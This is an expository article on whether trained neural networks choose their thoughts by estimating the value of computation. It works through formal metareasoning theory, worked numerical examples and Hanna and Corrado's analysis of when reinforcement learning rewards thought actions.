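# Do trained neural policies reason about what to think about?

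## The question and how it can be tested

Metareasoning means deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. A computation, or thought, is any internal step that changes an agent's beliefs or intentions without changing the outside world, such as following a line of chess moves in one's head. Because thinking takes time, an ideal reasoner would choose each thought by how much it could improve the decision. Trained neural networks also perform some computations and not others, and they may choose them by estimating something like this improvement or only by following learned cues and habits.

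Two chess players can study the same move for different reasons. One studies a line because the result could change her move, while the other always studies captures first. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, describe a position in which Black can take a pawn with the queen. The capture looks good at a glance but loses, because once the queen moves away from Black's king, White sacrifices a rook and forces checkmate. Both players would study this capture, and both could find the refutation. In another of their positions, a rook capture looks best both at a glance and after a deep search, so studying it changes nothing. The second player studies it anyway, out of habit. The first moves at once, provided she can tell beforehand that study won't change her mind.

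### Neural policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each available action in a given situation. In a neural policy, the rule is a trained network. The network takes what an agent observes, along with any memory the agent keeps, and produces the agent's next action. In a language model, that action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

The network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets them by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would improve a score and then makes those changes. In reinforcement learning the score comes from reward, and training makes the agent's actions that led to more reward more likely in similar situations. Engineers choose the reward and the training procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on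 network internals, states that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A network trained to win games may have learned any internal method that wins.

A trained policy can think inside its network as it computes an action, or it can select thinking as an action. Hanna and Corrado (2025) make this distinction in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*. A thought action changes the agent's own internal state or reasoning text, but it doesn't change the world and earns no reward by itself. Reasoning language models take thought actions when they write a reasoning trace, the text that comes before the final answer.

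Researchers can read a reasoning trace directly, but they need tools to study the computation inside a network. A probe is a simple model trained to extract one piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. In a causal intervention, researchers edit the activations or the weights and check whether behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts.

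### Three ways a network might pick its thoughts

In explicit metareasoning, a running system represents candidate thoughts, estimates how useful each would be for its current goal, and uses the estimates to choose among them. The standard measure of usefulness is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the thinking. Such programs have existed for decades. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald built an Othello player that took search steps in order of highest estimated utility. It soundly beat a conventional search program that used the same formula to evaluate positions, while examining significantly fewer positions.

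Engineers can also build such an estimate into a neural network. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a network that predicts future states and can revise each prediction up to four times. A component forecasts the gain from one more revision, and the network continues only while the forecast exceeds a threshold. This still falls a little short of the ideal, because the component learns from reductions in prediction error, and a more accurate prediction does not always lead to a better decision.

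The estimate need not be exact, and it may be learned. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that choosing computations optimally is intractable, and that people appear to get around this by learning to predict the value of a mental operation from features of the task and their current beliefs. A network that did the same would still count as an explicit metareasoner, as long as it used those predictions to choose its computations.

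A learned thinking policy does not predict how valuable a thought will be. It maps situations directly to next thoughts, though training may have fitted that mapping to thoughts that proved valuable. The method in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) shows how the value of thinking can shape a model without being represented in it. The method generates chains of reasoning, scores and filters them in a way that accounts for the value of computation, and fine-tunes the model on the ones it keeps. The scoring is part of the training procedure, and the finished model may simply write the kind of reasoning that scored well during training. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* makes a similar point about human shortcuts, which people can acquire by learning about value and then apply without considering value.

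A fixed habit is a tendency to think a certain thought that does not change when the thought becomes more or less useful, such as studying captures first whatever the position. Such habits can be sensible. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people rely on a "habit of thought" that brings to mind options that were good in the past, then carefully evaluate those few to choose one. They simulated agents with 1,000 possible actions and limited time. When the actions' values changed with circumstances, agents did best by calling up between 2 and 12 options based on past value and evaluating only those. Agents that evaluated every option, or acted on past value alone, did worse. A single system can therefore use habit to propose what to consider and then use an estimate to take over from there.

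Explicit metareasoning and a well-trained thinking policy can be indistinguishable on familiar problems. Suppose an explicit metareasoner always picks the most valuable thought in each of a thousand kinds of position. A network that has only learned which thought goes with which kind of position will produce the same thoughts in the same order, so no record of behaviour on those positions, however large, can distinguish the two. Russek and colleagues analysed more than 12 million online chess games and found that people think longer where deeper search would improve the move. They conclude that players may be estimating the benefit of thought, or may be using rules of thumb that make them act as if they were.

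### What to think about, how long, and when to act

Callaway and colleagues use the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run simulations, each of which gives noisy evidence about one city. She has to choose which city to simulate next (what to think about), how many simulations to run (how long to think), and when to stop and give the order (when to act). If the storm waited for her, how long she thought would determine when she acted. When the world keeps changing, these are separate choices. For example, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, built Pac-Man agents that keep moving by fast reflex for up to three frames while a slower search runs in the background.

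A system may adapt one of these choices and leave another fixed. Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network to set how long the search runs, while the search algorithm's own rules determine which lines it explores. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a policy to switch between reacting and planning according to a score of the reactive controller's uncertainty. Hanna and Corrado mention Thinker, an architecture that learns which planning steps to take but always takes the same number before each move.

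Of the three choices, what to think about is the hardest to observe, and it is the one that matters for whether networks reason about their thoughts. Most experiments instead measure duration or timing, because seconds, simulations and tokens are easy to count. These measurements are still relevant, since a network that can estimate how useful a thought will be could use that estimate for all three choices. But a network can also time its thinking well while following the same routine every time it thinks.

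### Five tests

The following tests are working criteria, drawn from research on people, animals and networks. None of them is decisive alone.

In the cost test, an experimenter changes the penalty for thinking, perhaps by speeding up the clock or penalizing the agent for each token, and measures whether the agent thinks less and which thoughts it drops. Human chess players pass a coarse version of this test. Russek and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking as the gain in the probability of winning. As that benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Within a given type of game, though, the time left on the clock affected players less than it should have. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may store a typical thinking time for each type of game and reuse it. Players using such a rule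 would still pass the coarse test, so a pass excludes a habit that ignores the penalty but does not exclude a learned policy. Little can be concluded from a failure if the agent could not observe the penalty.

The stakes test measures whether an agent thinks more when more depends on the decision. The main confound is difficulty, because in many tasks people respond more slowly when there are more options or the choice is harder, whatever the reward. A clean experiment therefore keeps the problem the same and changes only the penalty for a mistake. The penalty for thinking must also stay fixed, because if it rises in proportion to the stakes, an ideal thinker has no reason to change anything. The experimenter should also judge the agent by what it could have known beforehand. Russek and colleagues found that players thought longer in positions where the outcome of deeper search was uncertain,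 even when that search would only have confirmed their first choice. The extra thinking wasn't wasteful, since the players could not have known this in advance. An agent that passes the test is sensitive to stakes, but it may be responding to a learned cue, such as an exposed king.

Psychologists have long used a goal-change test, called outcome devaluation, to separate habits from goal-directed actions. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food, let them fill up on that flavour for 45 minutes, and then measured how much they pressed when the lever delivered nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour. This indicates that they were pressing to get the food, because habitual pressing would have continued regardless of which flavour they had eaten.

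Morris and colleagues applied the same logic to thoughts. They asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds, and then to choose something to cook for dinner. Afterwards, participants listed every food that had come to mind and rated how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the situation. Of those foods, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for liking, but only 49% did for suitability. Existing preferences affected which foods came to mind more than suitability did, though both had an effect.

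The test can mislead if the subject never registers the new goal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many apparent habits in human experiments arose this way, because participants who had supposedly eaten their fill still wanted the food. When the researchers used money instead and turned one of the rewards into a loss, far fewer people appeared to act from habit, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. For a neural policy, the experimenter has to check that the network has registered the new goal before attributing its thoughts to habit. Passing the test is also ambiguous, because a network trained on many goals may have learned which thoughts go with each of them. Testing with a goal that was absent from training gives stronger evidence.

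The unfamiliar-situation test measures whether a policy still chooses sensible thoughts in situations unlike those in training. A learned thinking policy is fitted to what was useful in the past, so it should choose poorly when the old cues no longer indicate what is worth thinking about. The best test cases deliberately make those cues misleading, for example with positions full of captures in which only a quiet move matters. Neither outcome is conclusive, though. A learned policy may pass because learned mappings sometimes generalise well, or because a situation that looks new to a person resembles the training data in ways that affect the network. An explicit metareasoner can fail if it learned to estimate the worth of thoughts from the same familiar situations.

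The remaining test looks inside. The intervention test asks whether the network holds an estimate of a thought's worth, and whether altering that estimate changes what it thinks next. A probe can suggest where to look, but Barez and colleagues stress that information a probe can read may play no part in what the network does. One remedy, amnesic probing, erases the information and watches for an effect. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction along which the probe reads the estimate, the edit replaces *h* with

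*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *w* and keeps the rest. Another technique, activation patching, copies that part over from a different input. In the chess case, researchers could take it from a position where studying captures matters and insert it where studying them is pointless. If the network holds such an estimate and chooses by it, it should now study the captures.

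Both null and positive results of this kind can mislead. An erasure may have no effect because the network holds a second copy of the information or reaches the same behaviour by another route. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in the last layer of image networks that count objects, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even though probes could read little of the count from them. Positive results also depend on assumptions. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, lists several for activation patching, including that the edit does not activate a normally dormant pathway.

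It is also difficult to show that a network estimates how much a thought is worth. Any network that selects thoughts must contain some quantity that rises before it studies captures and pushes it to do so, because that quantity is its tendency to study captures. Increasing it will produce more study of captures whether the network is following a fixed habit or reasoning explicitly about what to think about. To show that the quantity is an estimate of worth, researchers would have to find that it tracks the expected improvement in the decision as the penalty for thinking, the stakes and the goals vary, including in cases where the usual thought is no longer the useful one.

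## A planner that chooses its thoughts by expected value

Researchers need an exact definition of a thought's value to test whether a quantity inside a network tracks it. Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) sets out the theory behind their Othello player. In this theory, a thought has value only when it leads to a better action.

The idea grew out of Howard's 1966 work on how much a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact before choosing. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) reports that Matheson extended this work to computations in 1968, and that I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) notes that the value of a computation reduces to gain minus cost when one can score the decision and the thinking separately and add the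 scores.

### Thinking as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard description of a problem in which an agent makes one choice after another. It lists the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. A metalevel Markov decision process applies this description to thinking. The state is what the agent currently believes, and the actions are computations. A computation moves the agent from one belief to another. The agent can't know beforehand which belief it will reach, but it can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Every computation has a cost, and one special action ends the thinking and carries out whatever looks best at that point. (Hanna and Corrado's thought decision processes instead put thoughts and outward actions into a single process.)

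The emergency manager's belief is the probability, for each city, that the tornado will seriously damage it. Each simulation is a computation that updates one of these probabilities. Stopping means issuing the evacuation orders that look best given all of them.

Let *U*(*b*) be the expected value of acting immediately on belief *b*. Let *c* be a computation and *b*′ the belief that results from it. The most the agent can expect from belief *b*, if it thinks and stops optimally from then on, is

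*V*(*b*) = max { *U*(*b*), max over *c* of ( E[*V*(*b*′)] − cost(*c*) ) },

where E stands for the average over the beliefs that *c* might produce. The value of computation is then

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[*V*(*b*′)] − cost(*c*) − *U*(*b*).

The value of computation (VOC) of a computation *c* is how much better the agent expects to do by performing *c* and continuing optimally than by acting now, after subtracting the penalty for all the thinking along the way. Stopping has a VOC of zero. An optimal agent therefore performs the computation with the highest VOC, and stops and acts when no computation has a positive VOC.

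Hay and colleagues proved that an optimal planner's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information (the improvement it would expect from learning everything relevant) divided by the penalty for one computation. If perfect information would improve the decision by 1 and each computation carries a penalty of 0.3, the planner performs at most 3.3 computations on average. It may perform many more in a particular case, because the results of successive simulations sometimes cancel out and return the planner to its original belief. If thinking was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again, since past penalties don't affect what the planner should do next. The total penalty can therefore exceed what the decision is worth.

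### Studying the option that looks worse

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. B is worth 8 on average, so a planner that had to act at once would take A. Now suppose the planner can first find out what B is worth, with a penalty of 0.3 for the computation. It then takes B if B is worth 12 and A otherwise. This raises the expected result from 10 to (12 + 10)/2 = 11 before the penalty, so the value of computation (VOC) is 11 − 10 − 0.3 = 0.7.

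A's 10 could also be an average, with A really worth 9 or 11. Finding out which would again subtract 0.3 from the planner's return. But A beats B's average of 8 either way, so finding out can't change the choice. It wouldn't change the choice even if the planner knew B's value, because 9 and 11 both lie between 4 and 12. The VOC of refining A is therefore −0.3 if the planner acts immediately afterwards. If the planner could then study B, the full formula would give refining A a VOC of 0.4, because studying B would still add 0.7. Studying B first would still be better by 0.3, the amount lost by refining A.

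The planner thus studies B, the option that looks worse. A planner that always studied the favourite would spend computation on A and gain nothing. Always studying the runner-up would also lead it to B here, but that rule would fail in other problems. For example, if B were certain to be worth 8 and A were worth 4 or 16, the planner should study A, the favourite.

This planner also responds to changes in the penalty for thinking, the stakes and the goal without further learning. If the penalty for studying B rises to 1.2, its VOC falls to −0.2 and the planner acts at once. If every outcome becomes ten times as valuable and the penalty stays at 0.3, the VOC rises to 9.7. If a new goal makes A worth 13, studying B becomes pointless, because even B's good outcome of 12 would be worth less than A.

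Widely used search programs have also spent too much computation on moves that already look best. UCT, an algorithm at the core of a successful Go program, uses a formula designed for slot-machine problems to choose which line to simulate. Every pull of a slot machine has a real payoff, so it makes sense to avoid machines that seem to pay badly. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that UCT therefore neglects options that currently look poor, and that its formula has no rule for when to stop simulating. They replaced its method for choosing which first move to simulate with an estimate of the value of information, and let the program save unused simulations for later moves. On a small Go board, the modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original.

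The slot-machine problem also has a simple solution that metareasoning lacks. Under standard assumptions, a player can score each machine using only that machine's record and always play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues showed by counterexample that no such scores work for choosing thoughts. In their example, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Checking either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the planner's reward. When the known option is worth very little, the planner should check the first option, which might turn out better than the second. When the known option is worth 1, it should check the second. The value of a thought therefore depends on all the options, including ones the thought isn't about. One could test a network for this by raising the value of the known option and seeing whether the network switches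 from examining the first option to examining the second.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

Computing the VOC exactly requires working out every sequence of thoughts that might follow. Russell and Wefald used a simpler approximation that treats each computation as if it were the last:

VOC₁(*c*, *b*) = E[*U*(*b*′)] − *U*(*b*) − cost(*c*).

The only change is that *U* replaces *V*, so the formula measures what the planner would gain by thinking this one thought and then acting. It gave the right answer for A and B above, where a single check was enough to decide.

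A planner that looks one step ahead fails when a thought is useful only in combination with another. Let A be worth 10 again, and let B be worth 8 + *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are each +1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance. Each check reduces the payoff by 0.1. If the planner checks *x* and finds +1.5, its estimate of B rises to 9.5, which is still below 10. If it finds −1.5, the estimate falls to 6.5. Neither result changes the choice, so VOC₁ is −0.1. The same is true of *y*, so the planner takes A without checking either.

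A better plan is to check *x*, then check *y* only if *x* is positive. Both are positive one time in four, and B is then worth 11, which is 1 more than A, so the expected gain is 0.25. The planner always makes the first check and makes the second half the time, which subtracts an average of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 from that gain. The true VOC of checking *x* is therefore 0.10, and the planner should begin.

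The emergency manager faces the same problem. In Callaway and colleagues' version, the manager loses 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. Before any simulation, each city has a 10% chance of serious damage, so the expected loss from staying put is 2 and the manager should evacuate. If one simulation shows no serious damage, the chance falls to 5% and the expected loss to 1, the same as for evacuating. A second such simulation lowers the chance to about 3.3%, which makes staying put the better choice. A manager who looked only one step ahead would therefore see no benefit in the first simulation of any city.

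The one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the rule calls for another computation, the optimal policy also continues computing. The rule is optimal when returns diminish, meaning each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

One fix is to consider any number of further computations, provided they all concern the same option. Hay and colleagues call this the blinkered policy. It solves the example with *x* and *y*, since both checks concern B. In their simulations with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which soon reached beliefs that no single computation could overturn. But the method requires each computation to inform the planner about only one option, and in route planning one discovery often affects several routes.

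Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, defines two kinds of value for an action. One assumes that the agent will do no more thinking, and the other assumes that it will do an unlimited amount. Real agents fall in between, so the value of a thought depends on whether they will have time to follow it up. In Sezener's example, a chess player short of time may reasonably ignore a complicated move because she won't be able to work through the complications.

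### Which memory to revisit

In the examples so far, the planner has one decision to make now. An animal in a maze has many decisions ahead, and it can improve its plan for any of them. *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (Mattar and Daw, 2018) proposed a rule for choosing among these improvements. Mattar and Daw wanted to explain why cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire at particular places in a maze also fire in sequence while the rat pauses, as if it were retracing a route.

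Mattar and Daw treated each of these events as a computation. The animal recalls a step it once took, including the place, the move and what followed, and uses it to update its estimate of how good that move is. The value of revisiting the step is

gain × need.

Gain measures how much the update would improve the choice at that place. If π(*a*) is the probability of choosing move *a* there, and *Q*(*a*) is the estimated future reward of that move after the update, then

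gain = Σ [π after(*a*) − π before(*a*)] × *Q*(*a*),

summed over the available moves. An update that leaves the choice unchanged has zero gain, like refining A in the first example. Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit that place in future, with sooner visits counting for more.

Suppose an update at one junction would improve the outcome by 3, but the animal expects only 0.2 visits there, so the update's value is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. An update at a second junction would improve the outcome by 1, but the animal expects 0.9 visits, so its value is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The animal should revisit its memory of the second junction first.

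Need and gain produce different replay sequences. Before a run, need is highest for the places just ahead, so the simulated agent tends to replay steps forwards from where it stands. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest at the step just before the reward. Once the agent has updated that step, gain is highest at the step before it, so replay runs backwards. Experimenters have recorded both patterns in rats.

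This is a second formal answer to what to think about, and it resembles a one-step VOC applied to a whole plan. Calculating the gain exactly requires knowing the result of an update before making it, so an animal or a network could only estimate it, perhaps from a cue such as surprise. Replay that fits the rule could therefore come from a real estimate of gain and need, or from a simpler process guided by surprise and location that happens to make good choices.

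### Learning to estimate the value of a thought

Callaway and colleagues developed Bayesian metalevel policy search to avoid the failures of the one-step rule without calculating the VOC exactly. As long as further thinking does not make decisions worse on average, the benefit of starting with computation *c* is at least what the planner would gain by acting right after it. It is at most what the planner would gain from perfect information. The method learns where the benefit lies between these two limits.

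Its estimate of the VOC is

*w*₁ × VOI₁ + *w*₂ × VPI + *w*₃ × VPI-sub − *w*₄ × cost(*c*).

VOI₁ is the benefit of performing *c* and then acting, and VPI is the benefit of perfect information. VPI-sub is the benefit of learning everything about the part of the problem that *c* concerns. The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, and it can be larger to account for the penalty for later computations. To set the weights, the method runs the planner with different values on many simulated problems and records the average reward minus the penalty for thinking. An optimizer uses these results to choose the next weights to try.

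The problem with *x* and *y* shows why this works. Before any check, VOI₁ is 0 and both perfect-information terms are 0.25. If *w*₁ is 0 and *w*₄ is 1.5, the estimate for checking *x* is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, which is the true VOC. The estimate for checking *y* is positive after a good result for *x*, but after a bad one all the benefits are 0, so the planner stops.

The first of Callaway and colleagues' three test problems was deciding when to stop gathering evidence. The planner had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned planner scored within 5.2% of the optimum at every penalty level. Where the optimal planner would gather more than one piece, the learned planner beat the one-step rule by about 20% on average. The fitted formula also changed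 sensibly with the penalty, giving most of the weight to perfect information when the penalty was low and reducing to the one-step rule when it was high.

In the second problem, the planner also had to choose what to think about. It chose among two to five options, each with an unknown chance of success, and could simulate any of them before committing. In the third problem, it planned a route through a branching tree in which every location hid a reward of +1 or −1, and it lost points for each reward it revealed. The table gives average scores after deductions for thinking. Scores in the last column are per outward move.

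| Method | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy (adapted for routes) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not tested |
| Thinking as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned planner reached 99.1% of the optimal score of 0.660 for choosing among options. For routes, the researchers could calculate the optimum only for the two smallest trees, where the planner reached 98.4% of it.

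Of the methods tested, the deep Q-network is the closest to an ordinary trained neural policy. It is a neural network that learns to predict the total future reward of each available action, and here most of the actions were thoughts. It was therefore an explicit metareasoner, since it estimated the value of its thoughts and chose by those estimates, but it did worse than the one-step rule. This result is weak evidence about what neural networks can learn in general, because the network was a standard program with no special tuning. Callaway and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to its formula, which leaves only a few weights to learn.

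### The regress and the cost of choosing well

Estimating the value of a thought is itself thinking, and it takes time. A planner could also estimate whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Sezener notes that perfection at one level requires a lot of computation at the level above, and that a planner with a good basic reasoner may do better with no metareasoning than with perfect metareasoning. A moderate amount can still do better than either. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, slightly wrong adjustments often work better than a few slow, locally optimal ones.

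In practice, a designer can end the regress by fixing the top level in advance. Callaway and colleagues did this in the tornado problem by learning the weights before the emergency. Choosing each simulation then took one to three milliseconds, and running it took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even assuming that choosing took much longer, the manager lost at most one simulation and still made better decisions than one who spread simulations evenly over the cities. Callaway and colleagues found that metareasoning is worthwhile as long as thoughts take substantially more computation than choosing them. Inside a neural network, a single step of thought may take little more computation than estimating its value, which weakens the case for making the estimate.

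The number of possible beliefs causes a separate problem. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, studied a planner that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and thinks by extending a tree of possible futures. Its state includes which parts of the tree it has explored, and the number of ways to explore part of a tree grows exponentially with the tree's size. They made the problem more manageable by proving that, in this setting, whenever the optimal planner thinks, it then takes a different action from the one it would have taken without thinking. The result does not hold in the example with *x* and *y*, where the optimal planner usually keeps its original choice after a check because it can't tell in advance what the check will find.

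Bayesian metalevel policy search also slows down on large problems. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* that its running time grows exponentially with the number of locations in the planning problem. They reduced the running time by having the planner choose a destination before planning how to get there. This let them discover good strategies for larger problems, and people who learned those strategies planned better on tasks up to eight steps long. The method depends on the problem having a small set of sensible destinations.

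In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three very simple versions of metareasoning are all at least NP-hard. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Their first problem is how to divide thinking time among several tasks. In their example, a newspaper company has until morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should drop that plan and spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. The problem becomes easy if returns always diminish, but Conitzer and Sandholm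 observe that many algorithms make no progress during an initial setup phase.

The second problem is to decide which options to evaluate when time is limited. It remains hard even if each option allows at most one step of evaluation and every outcome is worth −1, 0 or 1. The third is to choose a sequence of questions that will reveal the state of the world. For example, a robot at the edge of a floor must find out whether the gap in front of it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since only that test could settle the matter by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen, then choose the second test based on what it hears. This problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe makes it harder still.

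If the standard beliefs about hard problems are correct, these proofs rule out a fast method that is always optimal. They don't rule out methods that are usually optimal or always close to optimal, and Conitzer and Sandholm say that they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. The proofs do mean that a trained network's mistakes in choosing thoughts aren't enough to show that it is following habits.

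### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by changing what has to be optimal. Instead of asking for the best sequence of thoughts in each decision, they ask for the best program that a particular machine can run. If *M* is the machine and **E** the set of situations it will face, a bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = argmax over programs *l* that *M* can run of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**),

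where *V* is the average utility of running the program in those situations. Any time the program spends choosing its thoughts already counts against it, because a slower program acts later. By definition some program is the best available, so this standard never demands the impossible.

Their main example is a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. It has several reading procedures, each with a known running time and average quality. Suppose one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, another takes 5 seconds with a quality of 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds with a quality of 0.7. If every letter must be sorted within 8 seconds, the best program always runs the 7-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program always runs the one procedure whose quality minus total time penalty is highest. The designer compares the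 procedures in advance, so the program doesn't compare them while sorting.

When letters arrive at unpredictable times, the best program can be a sequence of procedures, from quick and rough to slow and accurate. The machine uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. In a simulation, such a sequence performed about 7% better than the best single procedure at the most productive sorting speed. The designer still fixes the order beforehand, and the program doesn't estimate whether the next procedure is worth running.

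The best program for a machine may therefore do no explicit metareasoning. The sorting example only partly supports this, because Russell and Subramanian's simple machine can run only fixed sequences. A program on a more flexible machine could briefly inspect each letter and choose a suitable procedure, which might work better if letters varied enough. The general point follows from the definition, which ranks programs by how well they act, regardless of how they choose their thoughts. The best program estimates the value of thoughts only if doing so improves its actions enough to justify the extra computation. A fixed rule can work better when situations are predictable, but it becomes a disadvantage if conditions change. If the sorter's deadline fell from 8 seconds to 6, the program that always runs the 7-second procedure would never finish reading a letter.

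Russell and Subramanian expected that the details of optimal programs might be "rather arcane" and that learning would play a large part in finding them. Training a neural policy is this kind of search, limited to the programs that one network architecture can run. The program it finds depends on which thoughts the training process rewards.

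## When reinforcement learning rewards a thought

Thinking brings no reward by itself, so reinforcement learning can favour a thought only because of the outward actions that follow it. Hanna and Corrado worked out when this happens, and their answer depends on what the policy can do before training starts.

### Thoughts as actions

Their model, the thought Markov decision process, adds to an ordinary decision process a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule that determines which thought state each thought action leads to. At each step, the policy chooses either one outward action or one thought action, based on the state of the world and the current thought state. Thought actions change only the thought state, which outward actions leave unchanged.

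In a reasoning language model, the thought state is the reasoning text so far. The tokens of the final answer are the outward actions, because only they affect the score.

Each thought state gives the policy a complete set of responses to the world. A policy with two thought states therefore contains two sub-policies, and a thought action can switch between them.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, penalizes thinking because a reward delayed by *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*, and each thought adds a step. Hanna and Corrado apply the same discount to thoughts and outward actions. They note that if a thought takes only 1/*k* as long as an outward action, a discount of γ^(1/*k*) would fit better. They also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which suits board games and writing but not driving.

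They make three assumptions. Each thought action leads to exactly one thought state, as when a language model adds a token to its text. Rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent could gain by thinking forever to postpone a loss. And the agent can reach a positive reward from every state, because otherwise it would have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.

### Why an optimal policy never thinks

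Hanna and Corrado's Proposition 4 states that no optimal policy in this model takes a thought action. Suppose an optimal policy took *k* thoughts in some situation before acting. Its value there would be γ^*k* times its value in the thought state where it acts. A second policy could skip the thoughts and behave from the start as the first does after them. It would collect the same rewards *k* steps sooner, so the first policy would not be optimal.

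Thinking adds nothing to the optimal policy of Proposition 4, which already holds the right action for every situation. The planner in the previous section, however, has to compute which option is better, so it often does best by thinking first. A real network can't store the right answer to every question. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may be more useful to agents with too little capacity to learn every task, though they leave this to future work.

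### When training selects a thought

Hanna and Corrado analysed policy iteration to find out what happens before a policy becomes optimal. Policy iteration first calculates the value of the current policy in every state. It then updates the policy to choose, in each state, the action that would be best if the old policy made all the later choices. Nearly all model-free reinforcement learning follows this pattern.

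Let *v*(*s*, τ) be the value of the current policy when the world is in state *s* and the agent is in thought state τ. An outward action *a* is worth

*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*v*(*s*′, τ)],

where *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ the next state of the world. A thought that leads to thought state τ′ is worth

γ *v*(*s*, τ′).

By Theorem 5, if the update replaces the current policy's outward action with a thought, then *v*(*s*, τ′) is greater than *v*(*s*, τ). The update chooses the thought only if γ *v*(*s*, τ′) exceeds the value of every outward action, including the current policy's action, whose value is *v*(*s*, τ). Since γ is less than 1, *v*(*s*, τ′) is greater than γ *v*(*s*, τ′), and therefore greater than *v*(*s*, τ).

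An update selects a thought only if it leads to a better thought state and the improvement outweighs the discount. For example, if acting now is worth 0.62 and the new thought state is worth 0.656, then with a discount of 0.9 thinking first is worth only 0.590, so the update keeps the outward action. When an update selects two thoughts in a row, each leads to a better thought state than the one before, and thinking stops once the next improvement is too small to make up for the delay. This comparison resembles the value of computation (VOC), with the discount as the penalty, but the training algorithm makes it rather than the policy.

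### The corridor

Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theorem with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right end. The agent has two thought states. The untrained policy always moves left, away from the goal, in the default thought state and always moves right in the other. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward for reaching the goal can be set at 1.

When the agent is five moves from the goal, moving directly brings the reward on the fifth move, after four steps of delay, so its value is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Switching thought state first adds a step, which reduces the value to 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The untrained default never reaches the goal, so its value is 0.

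Moving directly is the best plan, but the first update selects the thought because it evaluates each action with the old policy making all later choices. After a single move right in the default thought state, the old policy would go back left, so that move is worth 0. The thought is worth 0.590 because the new thought state persists, and in that state the old policy keeps moving right. Next to the goal, however, moving right is worth 1 and thinking first is worth 0.9, so the update selects the move.

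Later updates remove the thought, working backwards from the goal. At the second update, moving right from two steps away is worth 0.9, because the policy now finishes directly from the next position, while thinking first is worth 0.81. Farther out, the two choices tie because the agent would still have to think once either way. If ties leave the policy unchanged, each update extends the direct route by one position, and the fifth update removes the thought at five moves from the goal. This matches the stages Hanna and Corrado plot. After four updates, the policy moves directly when near the goal and thinks first when far away, and after ten it never thinks.

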